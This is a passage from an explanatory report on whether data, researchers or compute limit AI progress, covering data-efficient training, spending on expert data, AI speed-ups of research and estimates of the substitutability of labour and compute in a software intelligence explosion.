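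The estimated limits depend on extrapolation, but the best ensemble the researchers built, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, already did as well as training on 3.75 times as much text would. Because an ensemble takes a lot of computing power to run, they also trained a single small model on a mix of the original text and text written by an ensemble of eight. This model kept 83 percent of the benefit. The methods also worked on specialised text. After extra training on 4 billion tokens of mathematics, an ensemble averaged 40.6 percent on three sets of maths problems, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained in the usual way on the full collection of 73 billion tokens.

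Other groups are looking for similar gains. Xu and colleagues trained their models to predict the next token from text with some words hidden, as well as from the original text. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, but it required processing every batch twice. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines several ways of altering text between passes to delay memorisation.

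These experiments are good but very small. The largest training set that Kim and colleagues tried had 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/20,000 as many as the worked run. They found similar gains at each size they tested, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about training on trillions of tokens. Even if the fivefold gain held at the frontier, it would cover only a little over two years of growth in demand for text.

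It would also take a lot of compute. Training five models of 1.4 billion parameters for about 16 passes over 200 million tokens takes 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. Training one model once on the same text, at 20 tokens per parameter, takes 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, about 11,000 times less. If that ratio held for the worked run's 34 trillion tokens, the ensemble approach would take about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, which no developer will have for years. Versions that use less compute will give smaller gains. So compute can make up for missing text, but frontier developers don't have the large surplus of compute that these studies assume.

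### Making better data

Filtering is the easiest way for researchers to improve training data. Villalobos and colleagues describe a training set of 5 trillion tokens, taken entirely from Common Crawl, that was carefully filtered and deduplicated. It produced better models than curated collections of books, reference works and similar sources. In another experiment, keeping only a tenth of the original crawl gave the best results, and repeating that tenth worked at least as well as adding any of the rest.

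A developer that keeps only a tenth of its text after filtering has to start repeating it in training sooner, which is a drawback when text is scarce. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on a heavily filtered collection and found that models began to memorise it after about as many passes as in the original experiments. How strict the filter should be therefore depends on how much compute the developer has. Mixing in other material can help. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* cites work on bilingual models in which good text in one language partly made up for a lack of text in the other.

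It's hard to say how much further filtering can go. In two studies that Villalobos and colleagues cite, better selection brought modest gains, equivalent to having about 20 percent more data in one and less than three times as much in the other. Stanford HAI is more hopeful. It says careful pruning and curation gave Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, results "comparable" to those of Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger. But in its own chart of a mathematics competition, Olmo 3 scores 78.1 percent and Grok 4 scores 92.7 percent. The two models also differ in much more than their data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of curation.

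Compute can produce new text as well as clean up old text. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is more than the worked run needs. Developers call AI-written training material synthetic data. There is enough of it, but a model trained on another model's output may learn its mistakes and lose the variety of human writing. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace human text in pre-training. Mixing the two can speed up training, sometimes five- to tenfold, but the finished models are no better than those trained on human text.

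Synthetic data works much better where a program can check the answers. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned from machine-made geometry problems. In mathematics and programming, a developer can generate many solutions and keep the correct ones. Stanford HAI also reports good results from synthetic data in post-training, including for reasoning. These successes support the claim that compute can replace human data in such fields, but they provide little evidence about fields where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

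For much skilled work, developers pay people to supply the missing training data. In its Mercury project, OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Other companies build reinforcement learning environments, each of which combines a task, the tools for doing it and an automatic way to score the result. The startup Mechanize makes difficult environments out of existing software, for example by having a model try to rebuild a program that people wrote. Experts can also set problems they couldn't solve themselves, as long as they can check the answer.

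### What developers spend on data

All this costs OpenAI and Anthropic billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI, but there is no itemised budget. Their suppliers' revenues give some idea of the amount. By mid-2026 Mercor, a marketplace for experts, reportedly had sales running at about $2 billion a year, and Surge AI had revenue of around $1 billion. Forethought warns that such figures overstate how much expert work goes into frontier models, because they include the suppliers' margins, simpler work and sales to other customers.

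Compute costs far more than data. OpenAI and Anthropic will spend at least $69 billion on compute in 2026. If they were the only customers of Mercor and Surge, their purchases would come to about 4 percent of that. Their total spending on data could be higher, since there are other suppliers and both developers also have their own staff working on it.

But an individual expert costs about as much as a junior researcher. An expert who works 2,000 hours a year at $150 an hour earns $300,000, compared with around $350,000 for a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic. A hundred such experts cost $30 million a year, which is what OpenAI spends on compute in a little over five hours.

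An input's share of spending should match its elasticity only if a developer balances its budget well and buys the input at a going price. Most training text costs almost nothing, so its share of the budget would be tiny however much the models depended on it. A small share therefore doesn't show that more text would help little. Spending is a better guide to the value of expert data, which developers pay for. If expert data had a much higher return than chips, developers should be buying more of it, unless they can't find enough suitable experts or can't turn the experts' knowledge into tasks that a program can score.

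*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) calculates what the training text that developers get for free would cost if they had to pay people to write it. It assumes that people write 30 words a minute, without stopping to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion. For each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model, and for GPT-4, 300 times as much.

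The worked run's 34 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words, which would cost $55 billion. That is more than a hundred times the $480 million for the chips, and slightly more than OpenAI's whole compute budget for 2026. Good writing actually costs far more. Kandpal and Raffel's method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce. At the 15th edition's cost per word, the text for the worked run would cost about $20 trillion.

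Kandpal and Raffel argue mainly that developers have a moral duty to compensate writers, but their figures also show how steeply the price of text would rise once developers had used up the web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying for new writing makes sense for small amounts of specialised data, but it can't replace the web.

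### Could a data shortage stop an intelligence explosion?

Forethought's article concludes that a lack of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In such an explosion, AI systems improve algorithms and data faster and faster while the supply of chips hardly grows.

This conclusion is about a later stage of AI progress. Forethought finds it plausible that data will limit progress before AI systems can match human researchers, and says that limited text has already reduced the gains from larger pre-training runs. If AI systems' skills continue to transfer poorly between tasks, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of AI research. So anyone who thinks data limits progress now can still accept much of the article.

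One objection to a later software explosion is that AI has always improved with the help of ever larger training sets, which can't keep growing. Forethought answers that forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. It adds that researchers can run any number of experiments on the same data. The second point is clearly right. The first is weaker, because past software progress took place while datasets were growing and improving, and nobody knows how fast it would have been if the data had stayed the same. Kim and colleagues have shown that models can get more out of fixed data, but they used thousands of times more compute per token, and a software explosion would have to happen with roughly the chips available at its start.

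Another objection, about quality, is that much of today's best data comes from human experts, who will have little left to teach AI systems that surpass them. Some evidence supports Forethought here, since reinforcement learning already produces better-than-human results on tasks that a program can score. For other work, Forethought expects AI systems to create better examples by thinking for a long time about each one, but this is conjecture.

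Forethought also argues that losing human teachers would slow every later stage by the same factor, so progress would still accelerate. In its example, going from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI takes four months, and going from there to superintelligence takes one. Without human teachers, these steps take six months and a month and a half. No data supports the assumption that the factor stays the same, and it might grow if better work is also harder to check. In the example, it would have to quadruple, from 1.5 to 6, before the second step was as slow as the first. But the four months and one month are invented, and if they were closer together, a smaller increase would be enough to stop the acceleration.

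The AI systems' own discoveries would create a further problem. Current models understand the Transformer because they have read millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that deal with it. If AI systems replaced it with something new, no such material would exist, and they might understand their own invention less well than the methods they had learned from people. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects AI systems to overcome it by writing the missing material themselves or by learning from fewer examples. This reply is mostly conjecture, because the evidence that AI-written text helps in pre-training is weak. It's more convincing for new programming methods, because the systems could test the code by running it.

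A commenter on the article doubted that an explosion could get that far, because good judgement about research at a moving frontier may require learning from few examples. If so, AI systems would have to learn about as efficiently as people do before progress could accelerate, and the explosion couldn't be what made them learn that efficiently.

Forethought relies most heavily on more efficient learning when it discusses the rest of the economy. The objection there is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought replies that, by the end of the explosion, AI systems would have found a way to learn a job from as little experience as a person needs. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from for each occupation.

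As evidence that such a method would work outside the data centre, the article cites AlphaZero, whose algorithm mastered several games, and the Transformer, which was designed for text but also works for images and sound. These examples show that one learning algorithm can handle many subjects, but not that it can do so with little data, since AlphaZero could play unlimited games and Transformers usually need enormous datasets in every field. The best evidence is that people can learn many subjects from little data. This proves that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI systems would quickly discover how to do it. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever become as efficient as human learning, though it thinks some other method probably will.

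Companies might also refuse to let AI developers record their work, because their knowledge sets them apart from competitors. A high enough price might persuade them, but Forethought gives an example of how bargaining could fail. Three firms each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, their industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, and the firm that held out gets $4 of that. When all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less, so that firm would do better to hold out. Forethought suggests that a developer could instead train a separate AI system for each firm and promise not to use its data elsewhere. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. But it also says that developers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

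## The view that researchers are the limit

Many of AI developers' trade secrets exist mainly in researchers' heads. Chinese researchers call them "recipes", according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* ("From interns on 5,000 yuan a day to salaries above 100 million"), an article on a Chinese business site. A recipe covers the size of a model, the mix of its training data, the route its training takes and many small tricks. People learn it mostly by trial and error on very large training runs. If only a few people know a recipe, extra chips and data will achieve little without those people.

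### A few hundred people

A recruiter quoted in the article estimates that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had a few hundred names on its 2024 list of core researchers to recruit. IT之家 reports that Matt Ward, who recruits for the programming-tool company Cursor, said that if only 50 people in the world can do a job well, he looks for those 50. Recruiters have an interest in making talent sound scarce, however.

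Companies pay leading researchers as if they were the limit on AI progress. In July 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them signing bonuses of up to $100 million to join its new superintelligence laboratory. *AI人才天价薪酬背后* ("Behind the sky-high pay for AI talent") (宁明亮, 2026) compares the conflicting accounts. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the offers were real, and cheap compared with the value these people create. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

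Simple arithmetic supports Mann's point. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A researcher whose ideas made that compute 1 percent more productive would save the company $500 million a year, five times a $100 million bonus.

But a bidding war can push up pay without adding to the supply of talent. According to 宁明亮, companies bid based on what they would lose if a rival hired the person. Over one year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785. In China, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team in a year, about 30 of them for Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Moves like these help followers catch up by spreading recipes between companies, but they don't add researchers to the industry.

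Experienced people are also scarce partly because compute is scarce, and more large clusters would let more people get practice. Nobody can learn to manage a training run on 10,000 chips without access to that many, and a recruiter cited by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training.

### What researchers said in 2022

Pay offers reflect what a few employers think, while *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of researchers themselves. The team, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveyed people in the United States who had published at leading AI venues or held AI jobs in industry. Between late spring and July 2022, it received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who finished, 67 percent worked in academia and 29 percent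 in industry.

Ninety percent of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. This is weak evidence about which input was scarce, since hardly any research succeeds without skill. Their spending priorities are better evidence. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute and a similar share would collect or clean data. Respondents also reported rejecting and abandoning projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

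These answers probably don't carry over to frontier laboratories. The respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough of it, and Gelles and colleagues accept that compute constrains work on large general-purpose models. Most respondents were academics, who can choose projects that need few chips. The survey also took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, at a time when far fewer researchers worked on large language models.

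Even in this group, 59 percent strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress. Only 40 percent expected it to drive the next decade's, while 53 percent expected better algorithms to do so. They expected less from a larger workforce than from better algorithms. Just 35 percent strongly agreed that having more researchers in the field would drive progress, hardly more than the 32 percent who said it had done so in the past.

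### Headcount and payroll

The workforce has grown rapidly since then. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, a rate that multiplies a company's staff by 12 in three years. It cites another that the staff of AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT's release. According to 宁明亮, Anthropic's research staff grew about 2.5-fold in a year.

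OpenAI's R&D compute grew about 2.7-fold in 2025. If its staff grew at the usual rate, compute per employee rose by only 17 percent. That is too small a change to conclude that either people or chips were becoming much scarcer relative to the other.

But compute costs far more than people. At $350,000 each, roughly what a junior researcher at OpenAI earns, a $50 billion compute budget would pay 143,000 people. Suppose OpenAI had 5,000 researchers who cost an average of $1 million each. Both numbers are invented and probably too high. The payroll would be $5 billion, about a fifth of the company's R&D compute bill if research and training took half of its compute, as in 2025. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. Unless pay per person rises by 30 percent a year, staff costs will keep shrinking relative to compute.

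As with expert data, the small share may just mean that companies can't find enough good people to spend the money on.

### Why more people add less than their numbers

Doubling a research staff doesn't double its output, partly because people duplicate each other's work. Two teams may test the same idea, or one may spend months on a problem that another has already solved. Economists allow for this with an exponent λ between 0 and 1:

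rate of progress ∝ (research effort)^λ

If λ is 0.5, a 2.4-fold increase in staff makes progress only 1.55 times as fast. Some growth in staff is also needed just to maintain the old pace, because researchers have already found many of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicate pages from training data.

New staff may also be less skilled or less experienced. A company that has already hired the best people it can find has to choose from the rest. At 2.4-fold annual growth, 58 percent of the staff at the end of a year have been there for less than a year, even if nobody leaves. 宁明亮 puts the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years. Steady 2.5-fold annual growth alone would produce a median of about nine months, so this figure doesn't necessarily indicate high turnover.

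The simplest economic models ignore differences in skill and treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that, as these models imply, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Having more workers is also different from having faster ones. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes "parallel" from "serial" acceleration. A fourfold parallel acceleration is as useful as having four times as many employees with the same mix of skills. A fourfold serial acceleration is as useful as having the same employees do everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and meetings. The serial kind is much more useful. If a project has five steps that must be done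 in order, someone who works twice as fast finishes it in half the time, but adding a second person may hardly speed it up.

This may explain why companies spend so little on researchers compared with chips. Greenblatt guesses that research depends slightly more on labour than on compute. If he is right, the budget rule from Cunningham and colleagues implies that a developer should spend slightly more on labour, but the developer in the example above spends a fifth as much on labour as on compute. However, Greenblatt's guess is about making researchers faster. Hiring only adds researchers, and until recently no company could pay to make them faster.

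### From more code to more research

AI systems now work fast and can be run in large numbers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. An agent's workday isn't equivalent to a person's, though, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

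Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a different measure. It reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much extra research that increase in code implies.

He starts with a simple formula, in which β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI:

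research output = (code output)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps only with coding, then eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as much research. In Greenblatt's terms, this is a serial acceleration.

That formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work such as planning, thinking and discussion. (This σ describes two parts of a researcher's job. How well labour replaces compute is a separate question.) Kwa then tried other values:

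| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers should be spending less time on code and more on the rest, so AI must have made each hour of coding extremely productive for code output to rise eightfold. If code can stand in for other work, researchers spend nearly all day coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same increase. The two effects almost cancel out, but only by coincidence, and only when the increase is close to eightfold.

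The result depends much more on β, which Kwa sets at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. With β at 0.3 the speed-up would be 1.9, and with β at 0.7 it would be 4.3.

Kwa's estimate also depends on what the extra code is worth. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI systems also write more lines than people do for the same function. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.83 lowers the estimate further, to between 1.8 and 2.1. Some of the code is for things nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as an interactive chart of a project's tasks.

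Kwa estimates a speed-up of about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree. If AI makes code 1.5 times as long, and half of what remains after correcting for that is useless, the true increase in code is 2.7-fold and the speed-up is 1.6. That is close to the 1.55 Greenblatt guessed in April, with little confidence. A speed-up between 1.5 and 2.5 seems reasonable for mid-2026.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Even if the poll's median answer were right, it was about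 the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway, and Greenblatt points out that finishing current tasks four times as fast isn't the same as a fourfold serial acceleration.

All these figures concern researchers' output. The pace of AI progress also depends on compute, so it should rise by less than researchers' output does. METR tries to measure that pace separately in its October assessment of Anthropic.

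### Choosing the right experiment

Kwa's estimate assumes that AI helps only with code. Much of the rest of a researcher's job is judgement, which people in the field call research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Researchers with good taste need less compute to reach a result, and one who needs half as many chip-hours can do twice as much with the same chips. This makes skilled people especially valuable when compute is scarce. Anthropic believes people still have an advantage over AI in taste and judgement.

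*TasteVal* tests the experimental part of taste. It has eight research tasks, such as choosing pre-training data or fine-tuning a model, and gives each participant 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Participants decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same AI coder, Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments for everyone, so a model gains nothing from writing better code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt at each was used as the standard of comparison.

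Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard, reaching comparable scores with 2.3 times less chip time, though with only eight tasks the 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.4. Models' efficiency in chip time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout. So recent models have mainly become quicker at finding good solutions.

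The study is careful, but its tasks are easier than frontier research. Each has a clear score that researchers can check quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The best experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

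None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new invention. Most either tuned a known method or combined several. But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 percent tuned a known method, 72 percent combined methods and 8 percent modified one. A 40-hour task on one chip probably can't show whether AI has the kind of originality that companies hope to get for $100 million.

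It also can't show whether AI chooses good problems, because the participants were given theirs. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up very little of its agents' output. Anthropic tested a smaller kind of choice, using 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice in a session with Claude. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's in 64 percent of cases, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, the result shows that the models improved, but not that they have better judgement than people.

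### The tasks that stay human

If AI can code and design some experiments but can't choose the problems, the work left to people could limit how much it speeds up research as a whole. Tadepalli's model treats AI research as a large set of tasks that all contribute to the result. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. In the model, as AI does its tasks faster, people move to the remaining ones, which take up more and more of their time and eventually determine how fast research goes. OpenAI also expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

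Tadepalli derives a ceiling on research output when people do their tasks and AI labour is unlimited. If α is the share of work, measured in hours, that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then

maximum output = output of people alone × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

He uses 0.61 as his main value for σ, taken from a model of AI automation, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. The ceiling rises steeply as people's share of the work shrinks:

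| Share of work AI can do | Ceiling, σ near 0 | Ceiling, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 366 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

Anthropic might be close to the first row. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reports the company's figure for September. People may still do part of the work on tasks that Claude leads, so 26 percent could be too high a value for α.

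A rough illustration combines that share with OpenAI's 3.1 days of agent work per human day and assumes that an agent's day equals a person's. With σ at 0.61, the model gives 1.9 times the output of people alone. Ten times as many agents would raise this only to 2.1 times. If AI could instead do 52 percent of the work, the original number of agents would raise it to 3.3 times. In this example, the tasks that only people can do limit research far more than a lack of agents does.

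However many tasks are automated, output cannot exceed the total labour available, which in this example is 4.1 times that of the people alone. To go further, a company with a fixed number of chips has to make its agents do more work per chip.

In his model, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and no longer ones. METR estimates that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. Starting from Anthropic's figure, the human share would fall from 74 to 30 percent in a little over four months. That seems much too fast, perhaps because METR's test tasks are a poor sample of researchers' daily work. Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Deciding to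 abandon a project can take ten minutes and still require years of experience. The abilities of OpenAI's agents are also uneven. According to November figures relayed by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models.

Tadepalli himself doesn't think human tasks are the most likely obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. He ran 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, and in 80 percent of them the efficiency of AI labour was the tighter constraint. But that result depends partly on the rapid automation that METR's tasks imply, and his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

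### Research hours as a use of compute

Working agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve customers. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using over $600 of AI output a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using over $7,000. A junior researcher on $350,000 a year earns about $1,400 per working day, so the heaviest users' agents cost at least five times as much as a junior. By November some researchers' bills had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, since customer prices normally include a margin.

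AI labour can still make small experiments much cheaper. An average attempt at a *TasteVal* task cost $9,123 with a human expert and $282 with Opus 5.5. The full 40 hours of chip time cost only $100, so labour made up nearly all of the cost of the expert's attempt and about two-thirds of the model's. An experiment 1 percent the size of the worked run costs $4.8 million, so the saving on labour would barely reduce the total.

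## Can more research labour make up for scarce computing power?

A developer with plenty of AI agents and too few chips will try to use the agents to save on chips. This surely works up to a point, but people disagree about how far. Much of the argument is about σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute.

### What different values of σ imply

Let E be experimental compute, L research labour and R research output, meaning the pace at which a developer improves its software. With weights added, the textbook formula for two inputs becomes

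R = [aE^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of research output with respect to compute at the starting point. The exponent ρ is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = E^a × L^(1−a).

Suppose E, L and R all start at 1, and compute and labour have equal weights. Now hold compute fixed and multiply labour by ten. With ρ at −0.4,

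R = (½ + ½ × 10^(−0.4))^(−2.5) = (0.5 + 0.199)^(−2.5) ≈ 2.4

The same calculation with other values gives these increases in research output:

| σ | ρ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
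| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling exists because L^ρ shrinks as L grows whenever ρ is negative. With ρ at −0.4, L^ρ is 0.40 for ten times the labour, 0.06 for a thousand times and 0.004 for a million times. Eventually only the compute term is left, and R can't rise above (½)^(−2.5), which is 2^2.5 or about 5.7. The ceiling also depends on the weights, falling to 1.5^2.5, or 2.8, if compute has a weight of two-thirds and rising to 3^2.5, or 15.6, if its weight is one-third.

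The formula also gives the labour needed to make up for lost compute. Suppose a developer loses 90 percent of its experimental compute, through a shortage or a legal cap. To maintain its pace of research, it would need 2.5 times as much labour if σ is 2.58, ten times as much if σ is 1, and about 80 times as much if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is −0.4, no amount of labour would be enough.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) traces the use of −0.4 in this debate to a study of American manufacturing. In that study, Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated that σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. Epoch AI used their estimate as an example, and argued that substitution this weak would make a software intelligence explosion die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. It also said that there was no good estimate for AI research itself.

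### Estimating σ from what companies buy

Modellers have often just assumed an answer. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of the model, while granting that it could be a strong complement to labour. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, mainly because this is plausible and keeps the model simple.

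Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more of an input when it becomes cheaper, and the size of the change depends on σ:

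ln(E/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher should rise by σ percent.

Whitfill and Wu had to guess at much of their data. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They found some wages in the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI and filled the gaps from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They used cloud rental rates as the price of compute. No one publishes yearly figures for research compute, so they added up estimates of the training compute of each company's models and assumed that research compute was always one-third of the total. They chose this ratio because OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They also assumed that AI did none of the research labour before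 2025.

An estimate from 27 data points, each covering one company in one year, put σ at 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute very well. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data.

As final training runs grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced the amount of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which they calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. They then estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

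### Why the definition reverses the answer

An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both estimates. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. Over the same period, a developer's staff grows by a third, while its research compute and its final training run each grow eightfold.

Compute per researcher has risen sixfold because the price of compute halved, so σ = ln 6 / ln 2 ≈ 2.58. The developer seems very willing to use compute in place of people.

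If each experiment instead uses a fixed fraction of the final run's compute, eight times the research compute allows only as many experiments as before, or 25 percent fewer per researcher. Each experiment needs eight times the compute at half the price, so its cost has risen fourfold relative to wages. Experiments per researcher have fallen by only a quarter in response, which gives σ = ln(4/3) / ln 4 ≈ 0.21. By this measure, research labour seems to be a poor substitute for experiments.

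Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on whether small experiments remain informative as frontier models grow. If they do, the right input is the amount of compute, but if tests have to grow with the final run, it is the number of near-frontier experiments. Some methods, such as learning from human ratings, do not work at all on small models, which suggests that at least some tests have to grow. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises in proportion to the size of frontier runs.

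Whitfill and Wu see merits in both versions. The first uses better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate enormously, which should not have happened if that version described research correctly. This is a reason to doubt the first version, though it doesn't prove that the second is right.

### How far to trust the estimates

The weakest part of the study is the constant one-third ratio of research compute to training compute. It implies that every company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the second estimate relies on an input that never varies in the data. Training compute also appears on both sides of that regression, which is mostly why it explains 98 percent of the variation.

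If research compute in the invented example had grown only fourfold while the final run grew eightfold, both estimates of σ would change, to about 1.6 for compute and 0.71 for near-frontier experiments. The two definitions would still give different estimates, but the gap would be much smaller.

The study's estimates of research compute are also far too low. A critic calculated that Whitfill and Wu's method gives OpenAI about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of research compute in 2024, which would cost roughly $30 million, when the company spent around $1 billion. An error of the same proportion every year wouldn't affect σ, because the method uses only changes over time, but such a large gap makes it hard to believe that the proportion stayed constant.

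Another critic doubted that companies divide their budgets in the way the method requires. The critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by about 50 percent, while doubling its chips would raise it by only 18 percent, yet the company spends more on chips than on researchers. A company's purchases may not follow simple prices if it can't absorb new staff quickly or gets a discount for buying chips in bulk. Whitfill agreed that such effects would bias the estimate and that σ might not be constant over time.

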